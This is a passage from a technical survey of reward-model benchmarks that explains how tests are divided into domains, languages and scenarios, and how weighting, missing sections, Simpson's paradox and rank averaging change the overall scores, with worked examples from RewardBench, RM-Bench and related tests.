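Dividing a test by type of error shows which errors a reward model makes. The sets in Chat Hard do this, as does splitting Safety by whether the model should prefer a refusal. RM-Bench's division into Easy, Normal and Hard comparisons also does this, since it isolates errors due to style. However, someone has to construct or verify each kind of error, and the groups tend to be small. The smallest set in Chat Hard has 37 pairs, so one pair changes accuracy on that set by 2.7 percentage points.

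**Preference dimensions.** A third approach is to test which qualities of an answer a reward model registers. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces MRMBench, which covers six: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The researchers give the reward model a prompt and a single answer, rather than a pair to compare, and take the list of numbers it computes just before its final score. Without changing the reward model, they train a small classifier to predict a label, such as harmful or harmless, from those numbers. If the classifier succeeds, the information was present inside the reward model, but the final score may not use it, or may use it in the wrong direction.

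No model ranked high on all six dimensions. The table's row for UltraRM-13B, which lists 54.5% on harmlessness and 90.9% on coherence, looks like a misprint. No other model in the main table scores above 72.7% on coherence, and moving the last number in UltraRM's row to second position makes its six scores match those of RM-Gemma-2B, a much smaller model, to within 0.1.

That match is suspicious. Two such different models would be unlikely to score so similarly unless both classifiers had learned to output the most common label every time. If so, 54.5% on harmlessness means that the classifier found no usable information about harm in either model, which would fit UltraRM's poor results on dangerous requests. Five models likewise score exactly 90.9% on complexity, and they may do so without registering complexity at all. As with the model that always prefers refusal, a score is hard to interpret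 without knowing what a constant answer would get.

Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) built *M-RewardBench* by translating RewardBench into 23 languages with Google Translate. They had people check the translations and dropped prompts that had translated badly or depended on English-specific ideas, which left about 2,870 pairs per language. They also added 800 pairs that test whether a reward model can pick the better of two translations.

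Averages across languages hide large differences between models in particular languages. URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, a classifier-type reward model, averages 76.2%, slightly ahead of Llama 3.1 70B acting as a generative judge, at 75.5%, but in Hebrew URM gets 64.0% and Llama 74.7%. Tülu 2 13B DPO and Command R+ are also less than a point apart on average, but nine points apart in Persian (57.5% and 66.5%). Generative models lost about 3% on average compared with English, while the other types lost more than 8%.

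A score for a single language is still an average over tasks. On Chat, URM is 20.8 points less accurate in other languages than in English, but on Safety the gap is only 3.4 points. Much of the loss in Hebrew or Greek may therefore be in open-ended conversation rather than across all tasks, which the language scores alone would not show.

Because every language has the same pairs, researchers can also check whether a model prefers the same response in each language. Gemma 2 9B scores higher on average than Llama 3 70B, but Llama's choices differ less often between English and other languages. The method's main weakness is translation. Gureja and colleagues found that better translations raised the scores, so part of any gap between languages may come from the translation system rather than the reward model. Translated American prompts are also a poor sample of what people in Tehran or Jakarta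 ask.

**Scenarios.** *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) has the finest division, with real user prompts sorted into 49 scenarios, 37 for helpfulness and 12 for harmlessness. The researchers built more than 18,000 pairs from the answers of 14 language models. They adapted the scenarios from lists in the InstructGPT paper and a safety classifier before testing any reward model.

The best models performed fairly evenly on the helpfulness tasks, but their performance on harmlessness was uneven in ways that a single Safety score would not show. In scenarios related to sex, some of the leading models scored above 70% and others below chance. All of the leading models were weak on privacy and intellectual property.

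Dividing the test into domains leaves fewer prompts in each group. The 2,134 helpfulness prompts come to about 58 per scenario, and the 1,021 harmlessness prompts to about 85. Each prompt has several pairs, which makes the groups look bigger, but a reward model tends to get pairs that share a prompt right or wrong together. With 58 prompts, chance alone can easily move a score by several points.

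| Division | Example | Groups | Test material per group | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Lambert and colleagues | 4 | 358 to 1,431 pairs | Opposite errors share a score |
| Type of error | Lambert and colleagues, within Chat Hard | 6 | 37 to 134 pairs | Someone must build each error |
| Preference dimension | Huo and colleagues | 6 | About 1,000 labelled answers | 10,000 to 15,000 more labels for training each classifier |
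| Language | Gureja and colleagues | 23 | About 2,870 pairs | Translation errors count against the model |
| Scenario | Zhou and colleagues | 49 | About 58 or 85 prompts | Scores are imprecise |

### The same label on different tests

The same domain name can cover different things in different tests. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, report results for Chat, Writing, Reasoning and Safety, but their Safety domain contains no requests that a model should refuse. They used only harmless prompts and filtered out refusals, because they wanted four usable answers to each prompt. The best score there, 73.2% of pairs, doesn't measure whether that model would reward instructions for making a bomb.

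RMGAP tests whether a reward model adjusts its standard to what the user wants, which the usual labels miss. Each of its 1,097 items has four answers that differ in style, such as formality, length or technical level. For each answer, a language model writes a prompt for which that answer is the best choice. In one item about armed robbery, a request for a precise legal definition calls for the terse, formal answer, and a request to explain the term to teenagers calls for the casual, wordy one. A reward model that always scores the same style highest can be right for only one of the four prompts.

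Even the best of 24 models picked the right answer out of four only 49.3% of the time. Which domain was hardest depended on the type of reward model. These are best-of-4 accuracies for three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters:

| Model | Type | Chat | Writing | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Outputs a score | 56.1 | 45.2 | 42.0 | 53.4 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO | Trained with DPO | 32.4 | 31.2 | 29.4 | 31.3 |
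| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as verifier | Generative | 50.0 | 36.9 | 41.8 | 46.3 |

The Skywork model and the Qwen verifier score the same on Reasoning, but Skywork leads by eight points on Writing. Zhou and Li suspect that the length of the writing answers, 1,454 tokens on average, distracts generative models. A developer who tested only score-based models would have concluded that Reasoning was the hardest domain, and could have missed that a generative model is weakest on Writing.

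Zhou and Li also phrased every request in three ways and checked whether the ranking of the four answers stayed the same. Skywork's ranking did in 58.0% of cases. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to rank all four answers at once, it got 58.2% of pairs right but repeated its ranking only 1.6% of the time. Dividing the test into domains would not have revealed this instability, because it occurs in all of them.

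### Failures that no label marks

Any division depends on somebody having thought of the category. Two recent methods look for failures without one.

*Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, by Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), concentrates on the pairs over which two reward models disagree most. The researchers took 1,000 prompts from six benchmarks, rewrote them to make them new and harder, and collected five answers to each from a pool of 20 language models. Ten reward models scored everything. After rescaling each model's scores to run from 0 to 1, the researchers computed, for reward models A and B and answers 1 and 2,

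$$D = \left|\,[s_A(1) - s_A(2)] - [s_B(1) - s_B(2)]\,\right|$$

where $s$ is the rescaled score. If A prefers answer 1 by 0.6 and B prefers answer 2 by 0.2, then $D$ is 0.8. For each of the 45 possible match-ups they kept the ten pairs with the largest $D$, which made 450 in all. Claude Sonnet 4 decided which answer was better, and a Bradley-Terry model turned the wins into a ranking. Judging every possible pair would have taken 10,000 decisions.

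The ranking differed substantially from the one on RewardBench 2. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B came first, agreeing with the judge on 91.6% of its disputed pairs. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B came last with 24.9%, though it ranked far higher on RewardBench 2. It finished behind the old OpenAssistant model that got 4.3% on RewardBench's math pairs.

The last-placed model's rate of 24.9% means that it usually lost when it disagreed sharply with one of the other nine models, not that it is usually wrong. In most of these contests one model's win is the other's loss, so the ten agreement rates have to average about 50% (the actual average is 49.9%). The method doesn't measure how often such disagreements arise in ordinary use.

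The result also depends on the preferences of the judge, Claude. In a published example about lemmings, Claude preferred the fuller answer and a Skywork model preferred the shorter one. Luo and colleagues list a preference for short answers among the failures they found, but some readers would also prefer the shorter answer here. Still, three researchers who judged 200 of the pairs agreed with Claude 94.5% of the time, so its preferences aren't unusual. The ranking also stayed stable over five runs with different prompts and answers.

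The disputed pairs are more useful than the ranking to someone designing a test, because there are few enough for a person to read and name patterns that deserve their own domain. The researchers also trained a reward model on 4,500 such pairs. Its overall score on RewardBench 2 rose from 56.8% to 59.9%, but its score on the Focus domain fell from 64.2% to 58.8%.

The other method, from *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), changes the input and checks whether the reward model becomes less confident. Confidence is the Bradley-Terry probability that the model's scores imply for the chosen answer. Five of the ten kinds of change affect the prompt: emphasis marks, odd spacing, a random username, a random web link, and typing errors. The other five affect the answers: synonyms, greater length, Markdown, translation, and translation combined with Markdown.

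For each pair, they subtract the confidence after the change from the confidence before it. If the change had no systematic effect, a rise would be as likely as a fall of the same size, so randomly flipping the signs of the differences would give an equally plausible set of results. They do this many times and count how often the average loss is at least as large as the one they observed. If that seldom happens, the loss is probably not due to chance. They also report an effect size, which is the average loss divided by the standard deviation of the differences.

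By their count, 21 of 26 reward models failed this audit on RM-Bench's chat pairs. Translation and synonyms did the most damage. For FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, adding a meaningless username to the prompt had an effect of 0.50, meaning the average loss was half the typical spread of the differences. The largest effect was 0.91, for SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct when the answers switched to Markdown, although that model had looked fairly resistant to style on RM-Bench's Easy and Hard comparisons. The models were much less fragile on math and code than on chat or either half of safety.

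The audit complements accuracy but can't replace it. A model whose confidence in the right answer falls from 95% to 80% still picks that answer, so its accuracy doesn't change. A model that is confidently wrong both before and after the change passes the audit.

Zang and colleagues found that the results matter for training. They picked five reward models with low risk and five with high risk, and trained two policies with each, one on clean prompts and one on altered prompts and answers. The higher the reward model's risk, the worse the policy trained on altered data did against the one trained on clean prompts, with a rank correlation of −0.88. The link is likely to be weaker elsewhere, because choosing models from the two ends of the scale tends to inflate this correlation and the training prompts came from the same chat set as the audit.

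### Why choosing domains afterwards misleads

Once the results are in, anyone can find a weak group by looking through enough of them. Suppose a reward model has no special weakness in any of 49 scenarios, and a researcher tests each one separately with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{49} = 0.92$$

Reporting only the scenario where a failure appeared makes a chance result look like a real weakness. Zang and colleagues had 26 models, ten changes and five subsets, which gave 1,300 possible tests. At the 5% level, these would yield about 65 false alarms even if no model had any weakness. They therefore used a procedure that limits the expected share of false alarms among the failures reported. Such a correction works only if researchers count every group they examined, including those they tried and abandoned, and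 people rarely keep that count when browsing results.

Defining a domain from the model's errors is worse, because the definition itself produces the low score. For example, someone might read the pairs that a model got wrong, notice that many mention medicine, and define a medical domain around those examples. The pattern may be real, but confirming it requires new medical pairs.

Choosing the domains after seeing the results can also make a model look better than it is. A developer who sees UltraRM's results could report a single Safety score of 58.0 and omit the model's 39.2% on the prompts it should refuse.

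Choosing which models to compare after seeing their scores causes a similar problem. Zhou and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.57 between helpfulness and harmlessness among the top ten models on RMB, and conclude that the two goals conflict. But a model that is weak on one goal can reach the top ten only by being strong on the other, so the selection pushes the correlation down. Averaging the published pairwise and best-of-N scores for each goal gives a correlation of about +0.67 over all 19 models on the leaderboard. Models that judge helpfulness well therefore tend to judge harmlessness well too, though there may still be a trade-off among the best models.

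### A procedure for choosing domains in advance

1. **Start from the intended use.** List the prompts that the reward model will score and the mistakes that would do harm. For a medical chatbot, rewarding a dangerous dose and rewarding a needless refusal are different mistakes and need separate domains.
2. **Write a membership rule for each domain.** Another person should be able to apply it to a prompt and its answers without seeing any reward model's scores. Zhou and colleagues had three-way cross-checks on the category of each prompt.
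3. **Work out what simple rules would score.** Try always preferring the refusal, the longer answer or the one with more formatting. If such a rule gets far from 50% in a domain, split the domain into the pairs where the rule succeeds and the pairs where it fails, and report both parts.
4. **Count prompts before adding divisions.** Crossing four tasks with two directions of error and 23 languages makes 184 groups, so 3,000 prompts would leave about 16 in each. It is usually better to keep the few divisions that would change a decision and to collect more prompts for them.
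5. **Fix everything in writing before scoring the candidates.** That includes the list of domains, the domain of every pair, and the way the scores will be combined. A dated public file is enough.
6. **Keep separate data for exploring.** Disputed pairs, altered inputs and plain reading of errors all belong there. A pattern found this way can become a domain in the next version of the test, with pairs that nobody used to find it.

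## Averaging and weighting the domain scores

Whoever publishes an overall score has to decide how to combine the domain scores. The usual methods are all versions of one formula:

$$\text{Overall} = \sum_d w_d\, a_d \qquad \text{with} \qquad \sum_d w_d = 1$$

Here $a_d$ is the model's accuracy in domain $d$, and $w_d$ is the weight of that domain. The accuracies are measurements, but the weights are a choice. There are three common ways to make it:

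| Average | Weight of a domain | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Per-pair | Its share of the test pairs | How often is the model right on a pair drawn at random from this test? |
| Per-domain | 1 divided by the number of domains | How well does the model do if all domains matter equally? |
| Use-weighted | Its share of the comparisons in the intended use | How often will the model be right in that use? |

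The per-pair average pools all the pairs and ignores their domains. It therefore weights each domain by its size, which often depends on how the benchmark was built rather than on how much the domain matters. Liu and colleagues started with 984 code prompts for RM-Bench and kept the 228 for which GPT-4o had produced both a right and a wrong answer. Code therefore makes up 17% of the test. If all 984 prompts had survived, it would have made up 47%.

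To compute a use-weighted average, a developer has to estimate each domain's share of use, for example from logs of real prompts. If mistakes are worse in some domains than in others, the developer can multiply each share by the harm a mistake does there and rescale the results to add up to 1. The model with the highest score then has the lowest expected harm. Weighting corrects only the mix between domains, not differences within a domain, such as when a test's math problems come from competitions and the users' problems come from homework.

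### One table, averaged three ways

RM-Bench's 2024 results show how much the choice can matter. NVIDIA's Nemotron-340B-Reward is about fifty times the size of internlm2-7b-reward.

| Domain | Prompts | Nemotron-340B | internlm2-7b | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 129 | 71.2 | 61.7 | +9.5 |
| Safety | 441 | 87.5 | 85.5 | +2.0 |
| Math | 529 | 59.8 | 71.4 | −11.6 |
| Code | 228 | 59.4 | 49.7 | +9.7 |

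The prompt counts come from the benchmark's own table of statistics, and *EnGRICH* (2026), an October paper on training generative reward models with human critiques, lists the same ones. RM-Bench's official score is a per-domain average:

$$\text{Nemotron} = \frac{71.2 + 87.5 + 59.8 + 59.4}{4} = 69.5$$

$$\text{internlm2-7b} = \frac{61.7 + 85.5 + 71.4 + 49.7}{4} = 67.1$$

Every prompt yields nine comparisons, so weighting by prompts gives the per-pair average:

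$$\text{Nemotron} = \frac{129(71.2) + 441(87.5) + 529(59.8) + 228(59.4)}{1327} = 70.0$$

$$\text{internlm2-7b} = \frac{129(61.7) + 441(85.5) + 529(71.4) + 228(49.7)}{1327} = 71.4$$

Nemotron leads by 2.4 points on the first average but trails by 1.4 on the second, which counts prompts equally and so raises math's weight from 25% to 40%. Math is the only domain where Nemotron is behind. Nemotron scores 59.4 in its worst domain, compared with 49.7 for the smaller model, which is no better than guessing on code.

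Here are the same calculations for some other models in the table:

| Model | Per-domain | Per-pair | Worst domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1 | 72.1 | 54.5 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 70.0 | 71.8 | 54.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 69.5 | 70.0 | 59.4 |
| internlm2-20b-reward | 68.3 | 71.3 | 56.7 |
| GRM-llama3-8B-sftreg | 68.2 | 70.9 | 57.8 |
| internlm2-7b-reward | 67.1 | 71.4 | 49.7 |
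| BTRM_Qwen2_7b | 64.9 | 68.2 | 54.3 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 64.8 | 63.2 | 49.6 |

The top two of the 20 published models are the same on both averages. Below them, internlm2-7b climbs from tenth place to third, Nemotron falls from third to eighth, and SOLAR falls from fourteenth to last. BTRM and SOLAR, which seemed tied, are five points apart on the per-pair average. About 30 of the 190 pairs of models change order.

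### Finding the weights at which two models swap places

Since both models have the same weights, the gap between their overall scores is the weighted sum of the differences in the last column of the Nemotron table. The models tie when that sum is zero. Suppose math has weight $m$ and the other three domains share the rest equally. Nemotron's average lead in those three is (9.5 + 2.0 + 9.7)/3 = 7.07 points, so the tie is at

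$$7.07(1 - m) = 11.6m, \qquad m = \frac{7.07}{18.67} = 0.379$$

Nemotron is ahead of internlm2-7b unless math has more than 38% of the weight. That threshold depends on how the rest is split among the other domains. Splitting it in proportion to their prompt counts lowers the threshold to 32%, because Safety then gets more than half of the remaining weight and Nemotron's lead there is small.

A developer with a particular use in mind can skip the threshold and weight each domain by its share of traffic. For a math tutor whose traffic is 80% math, 15% chat and 5% safety, internlm2-7b scores 70.7 and Nemotron 62.9. For a coding assistant with 60% code, 20% math, 15% chat and 5% safety, Nemotron scores 62.7 and internlm2-7b 57.6.

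If one model scores higher than another in every domain, it has the higher average under any weighting. For example, GRM-llama3-8B-sftreg outscores the related GRM-llama3-8B-distill in all four domains, by 0.3 to 1.9 points. Checking for this first can avoid an unnecessary argument about weights.

The same arithmetic explains why the overall score stayed almost level when Wang and colleagues reduced style bias. Each difficulty level of a domain has a weight of 1/12 in that score. In the safety domain, harmless and harmful prompts share this weight, so Easy comparisons on harmless prompts have a weight of only 3.0%. Accuracy on those comparisons fell by 44.1 points, which lowered the overall score by 1.3 points, while a rise of 36.0 points on Hard chat comparisons raised it by 3.0.

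### RewardBench's mixed rule

RewardBench combines several kinds of weighting. Within Chat, Chat Hard and Safety, every pair counts equally. Reasoning has 447 math pairs and 984 code pairs, and Lambert and colleagues raise the weight of the math pairs until math and code count equally. Prior Sets, the section with the older held-out data, is a plain mean of its four datasets. The final score is

$$\text{Score} = \frac{\text{Chat} + \text{Chat Hard} + \text{Safety} + \text{Reasoning} + 0.5 \times \text{Prior Sets}}{4.5}$$

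The result is very different from pooling:

| Part | Pairs | Weight if pooled | Weight in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | 1.8% | 22.2% |
| Chat Hard | 456 | 2.3% | 22.2% |
| Safety | 740 | 3.7% | 22.2% |
| Reasoning, math | 447 | 2.2% | 11.1% |
| Reasoning, code | 984 | 4.9% | 11.1% |
| Prior Sets | 17,154 | 85.2% | 11.1% |

A pooled score would mostly measure agreement with the older preference datasets, and 45% of it would come from one collection of summaries. Under the actual rule, one Chat pair counts about 200 times as much as one pair of summaries.

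Each step in the rule can noticeably change a model's score. The Ray2333 model was much weaker on math than on code. If every Reasoning pair had counted equally, its Reasoning score would have been 80.7 instead of 73.9, and its overall score 1.5 points higher.

The half weight for Prior Sets is a judgment call. Lambert and colleagues cite noise and a lack of clearly defined tasks. The leaderboard's explanatory text, published by RewardBench, gives a different reason: developers could raise their scores by training on the matching training sets. Both are good reasons for giving the section less weight, but neither leads to the figure of one half. And the figure matters, as these two models show:

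| Model | Mean of the four main sections | Prior Sets | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| stablelm-2-12b-chat | 81.0 | 48.4 | 77.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 79.8 | 75.3 | 79.3 |

Stablelm leads RM-Mistral-7B by 1.2 points when Prior Sets is left out and trails it by 1.9 when the section is included. The two would tie if Prior Sets had 0.19 times the weight of a main section, so RM-Mistral-7B wins at half or full weight and loses only if the weight is below 0.19. Lambert and colleagues found that chat models trained with DPO, such as stablelm, generally do badly on the older datasets in Prior Sets. That weakness should matter to a developer who wants a model that predicts the choices of those datasets' labellers, but it is probably less important to someone who will use the model on code and safety prompts.

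### What happens when a section is missing

The RewardBench table has no Prior Sets result for prometheus-8x7b-v2.0, a generative reward model. Its published score of 75.3 is the mean of the other four sections:

$$\frac{93.0 + 47.1 + 83.5 + 77.4}{4} = 75.3$$

Leaving out a section gives the same overall score as assuming the model would have scored its own average there. For prometheus, that means a Prior Sets score of 75.3, which equals the best result of any model in the table. If it had scored 50, about what several of the chat models scored, its overall score would have been 72.4.

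Prometheus ranks twelfth in the published table. Dropping Prior Sets for every model lowers it to eighteenth, because six models that ranked below it gain more from the change.

The problem also affected the top of the leaderboard. In a discussion there titled *Separate Scores*, a user called Haoxiang-Wang pointed out that models without a Prior Sets result had an advantage, since scores on that section are usually lower than on the rest. The reward model ArmoRM scored 90.8 on the four main sections but ranked below a 70-billion-parameter model that scored 89.0 and had no Prior Sets result. The maintainers had already added a button to exclude the section, and they then excluded it by default.

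That solved the problem for the leaderboard, which is now frozen, but two versions of the score are still in use under the same name. ArmoRM's RewardBench score is 89.0 in the paper and 90.8 without Prior Sets. For stablelm, the two scores differ by 3.6 points. RewardBench scores from different sources are therefore comparable only if they use the same formula.

### RewardBench 2's equal weights

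RewardBench 2 (Malik et al., 2025) uses a simpler rule, the unweighted mean of the six domain scores. In its results table, the reward model QRM-Gemma-2-27B and the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a judge, are one point apart.

| Domain | Prompts | QRM-Gemma-2-27B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | 78.5 | 67.4 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | 37.2 | 57.5 |
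| Math | 183 | 70.0 | 85.2 |
| Safety | 450 | 95.8 | 90.9 |
| Focus | 495 | 95.4 | 84.1 |
| Ties | 102 | 83.2 | 80.9 |
| Per-domain average | | 76.7 | 77.7 |
| Weighted by prompts | | 83.0 | 79.1 |

The two models have similar averages but very different strengths. Gemini is 20 points better at checking precise instructions and 15 points better at math, while QRM is 11 points better on both factuality and focus. Weighting each domain by its number of prompts turns Gemini's one-point lead into a four-point deficit, because the two domains where it most outperforms QRM are among the smallest. Together they have a third of the weight in the official score but only 18% of the prompts.

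Even with equal weights, domains where scores vary more have more influence on the ranking. A domain in which all models score about the same can't separate them, whatever its weight. Among the 21 models in the table, Safety scores run from 88.1 to 96.9 and precise instruction following scores from 35.0 to 66.3. Because each domain has a weight of one sixth, the difference between best and worst is 1.5 points of overall score for Safety and 5.2 for precise instruction following. A model's place on this leaderboard therefore depends much more on how well it checks precise instructions than on how well it judges refusals.

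Some papers, such as *Beyond Rubrics*, leave out the Ties domain because its format doesn't suit their method. This also changes the weight of Ties, from one sixth to zero. In the 2025 table, the reward model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 scores higher than the much smaller Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B, 76.1 to 75.5, but without Ties it scores lower, 73.6 to 77.1.

Papers from 2026 often add another layer by averaging over whole benchmarks. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports these scores for its own system, built on the language model Qwen3.5-27B, and for an established reward model:

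| Model | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-RM (Qwen3.5-27B) | 85.0 | 91.5 | 82.1 | 86.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 | 85.6 |

JudgeBench has only 620 pairs but gets a third of the weight, and it accounts for most of Skill-RM's lead. If each benchmark were weighted by its number of comparisons, counting all nine per prompt in RM-Bench, Skywork would lead by 91.1 to 90.3. That weighting would be hard to defend, since RM-Bench would get 83% of the weight. But because Skill-RM's 0.6-point lead depends on the weights, it is weak evidence that Skill-RM is better in general.

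### Simpson's paradox

In all the reversals so far, each model was better in at least one domain. But a model can also be better in every domain and still have the lower overall score. Suppose two models are tested on 500 safety pairs and 500 math pairs. Model B, a generative reward model, reaches its output limit before giving a verdict on 300 of the math pairs, and the tester drops those pairs from its score.

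| | Safety | Math | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 450 of 500 (90%) | 310 of 500 (62%) | 760 of 1,000 (76%) |
| Model B | 440 of 500 (88%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 560 of 700 (80%) |

Model A is two points better on both safety and math but four points worse overall, an example of Simpson's paradox. According to *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (2021), the statistician Blyth gave the paradox that name in 1972, after a 1951 paper by Edward Simpson. University admissions are a standard illustration, and *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) uses a version of it to test the reasoning of language models. Department A admits a larger share of both science and humanities applicants than Department B does, but a smaller share of applicants overall, because the two departments attract different mixes of applicants.

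The paradox needs such a difference in the mix. Writing $w^A$ and $w^B$ for the shares of each domain among the pairs on which models A and B were scored, the gap between their overall scores splits into two parts:

$$\text{Overall}_A - \text{Overall}_B = \sum_d w^A_d\,(a^A_d - a^B_d) + \sum_d (w^A_d - w^B_d)\,a^B_d$$

The first part, +2 points in the example, compares the models on the same mix. The second part, −6 points, is the effect of the different mixes, because safety pairs are easier and make up 71% of Model B's test but only 50% of Model A's. The second part is zero and the paradox can't occur if both models are scored on the same pairs, or if the tester applies the same fixed weights to both models' domain scores. In the example, applying the same weights gives Model A 76 and Model B 74.

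Fixed weights don't correct for missing verdicts. Model B's 60% on math comes only from the pairs it judged, and those may be the easier ones. The tester could count the 300 missing verdicts as failures, which gives Model B 56% overall, or as coin flips, which gives 71%. Coin flips are fairer if the developer would pick an answer at random when the model gives no verdict. Either way, the tester should report the number of missing verdicts with the score.

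Comparing numbers from different papers carries the same risk, because papers often use different versions of a benchmark. *Beyond Rubrics* uses 1,763 of RewardBench 2's 1,865 prompts, and *EnGRICH* splits the same 1,763 into 5,289 pairs. *EnGRICH* lists 11,943 comparisons for RM-Bench, or nine per prompt, while *JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists 3,981, or three per prompt. If those three came from the diagonal of the style grid, for example, the score would be what RM-Bench calls Normal accuracy, and a model with a strong style bias would look better or worse than on the full set.

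### The case for a single average

The overall score is still useful despite these problems. A developer who has to choose one reward model needs some way to weigh strengths against weaknesses, and a weighted average makes that weighing explicit. Averages also use more data, so a score based on 1,327 prompts is less noisy than one based on the 129 chat prompts alone. As the RM-Bench table shows, the best models on one sensible average also tend to be near the top on another.

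The main objection to averaging is that a high score in one domain can make up for a low score in another. Su, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *RM-OPD*, show this happening during training. They trained a generative reward model on math data, then added code data and finally safety data, and measured its accuracy on RewardBench.

| Training data | Safety | Math | Code | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
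| None (base model) | 71.9 | 86.6 | 86.8 | 81.8 |
| Math | 68.9 | 96.4 | 91.6 | 85.6 |
| Math and code | 68.0 | 94.0 | 93.4 | 85.1 |
| Math, code and safety | 82.2 | 92.6 | 93.8 | 89.5 |

The math data raised the mean by almost four points while Safety fell by three. Someone looking only at the mean would have called that step a clear success. Su and colleagues treat such losses as a problem to solve, but their main result is a plain average over eight benchmarks.

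*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) found a similar pattern in language models in general, with 29.5% of pairs of models switching order between questions on science and questions on art and sports. With that many reversals, any overall ranking depends heavily on how the subjects are weighted. The easiest remedy is to publish each domain's score and number of test pairs next to the average, so that readers can apply their own weights.

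### Averaging ranks instead of scores

Some researchers want to average ranks instead of scores. In *What are the best systems?* (2022), Colombo, Noiry and colleagues object that benchmarks often average metrics with different scales, so the metric with the largest numbers determines the result. They would ideally use the Kemeny consensus, the ranking that disagrees with the individual rankings on as few pairs of systems as possible. Because this is very slow to compute when there are many systems, they approximate it with the Borda count, which ranks the systems on each task, adds up each system's ranks, and sorts by the total.

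Their objection is weaker for reward models, because pairwise accuracy always runs from 0 to 100%. It still applies when a benchmark mixes formats, as RewardBench 2 does with its Ties domain. It also applies in a weaker sense, because domains with widely spread scores dominate the mean.

Ranks remove that dominance by ignoring the size of every gap, and this can go badly wrong. Qian and colleagues rank 14 judge models by their average rank on four benchmarks. Two of the models come out like this, with ranks in brackets:

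| Model | JudgeBench | RewardBench | RM-Bench | PPE | Mean score | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Taught-Eval-70B | 63.06 (7.5) | 90.52 (3) | 74.64 (7) | 41.71 (4) | 67.5 | 5.4 |
| Skywork-Critic-70B | 65.81 (4) | 90.45 (5) | 74.50 (8) | 40.49 (6) | 67.8 | 5.8 |

Self-Taught-Eval has the better average rank but the worse mean score. On RewardBench it leads by 0.07 points, or about two pairs out of 2,985, which puts it two places higher. On JudgeBench it trails by 2.75 points, or 17 pairs out of 620, which puts it three and a half places lower.

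The order of these two models also depends on which other models are in the table. If someone added two judges that scored 64.5 on JudgeBench and came last on everything else, both would rank between the two models on JudgeBench. Self-Taught-Eval's average rank would worsen to 5.9 while Skywork-Critic's stayed at 5.8, so their order would reverse.

On RM-Bench, ranking the 20 published models in each domain and averaging the ranks puts GRM-llama3-8B-sftreg first, at 5.25, ahead of URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B (5.6) and Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (5.75). But ranking only these three against each other gives each an average rank of exactly 2, so the winner's lead comes entirely from where the other 17 models rank.

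Experiments on other benchmarks suggest that such flips are common. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) added the 30 systems on the leaderboard of GLUE, a language-understanding benchmark, one at a time in random order and checked whether each new system changed the order of the first two. This happened about eight times per run with the Borda count and never with the arithmetic mean. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) averaged language models' ranks on accuracy, speed and output length. On a set of history questions, adding the old model Llama-2 moved Claude 3 Opus from two places above GPT-3.5 to one place below it. The paper found such flips in 44 of 57 subjects.

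A theorem that Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 explains why no way of combining ranks avoids all such problems. It applies when there are at least three models and at least two domains, and the rule for combining them uses only the ranking in each domain. The rule should always produce a consistent ranking, put model A above model B whenever every domain does, and not let one domain decide everything. The order of A and B should also depend only on how the domains rank those two. Arrow showed that no rule can meet all these conditions for every possible set of rankings. The theorem does not apply to averaging scores, because averaging also uses the size of the gaps between them. However, averaging assumes that a point in one domain is worth a fixed number of points in another, and the weights set that number.

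Rank averages do have the advantage of being harder to game. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many of a benchmark's datasets a developer would have to train on to bring a given model to the top. They assumed that training on a dataset puts the model first on that dataset and changes nothing else. On BIG-Bench Hard, with 24 tasks and 4,507 models, the typical model needed 13 tasks if the leaderboard used the mean score and 22 if it used the mean win rate. A model's mean win rate is the average share of other models that it beats, and it gives the same order as averaging ranks when there are no ties.

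Reward model benchmarks have few domains, so a single domain can shift the mean even more. Any of the 20 models in the RM-Bench table would take first place on the official average if it reached 100% in its weakest domain and stayed the same elsewhere. The last-place model, Mistral-RM-for-RAFT-GSHF-v0, would rise from 62.7 to 74.5 if it scored 100% on code. Its average rank would be only 13.6, because it would still be last on chat and near the bottom on safety.

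## Estimating the highest accuracy that noisy labels allow

The averages in the last section treat 80% in one domain as equal to 80% in another. That makes sense only if a perfect reward model could reach the same score in both. When the people who labelled the pairs disagree, no model can match all of them. The accuracy ceiling is the highest expected accuracy that any model could reach against a given set of noisy labels. It may be near 100% for code that a program has checked and well below that for poems.

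### Differences in taste and mistakes about facts

Labels are noisy for two reasons. People may prefer different answers, as when one reader wants a short poem and another a long one. A labeller may also get a fact wrong, for example by missing a bug and choosing the broken program. Careful checking can correct only the factual mistakes.

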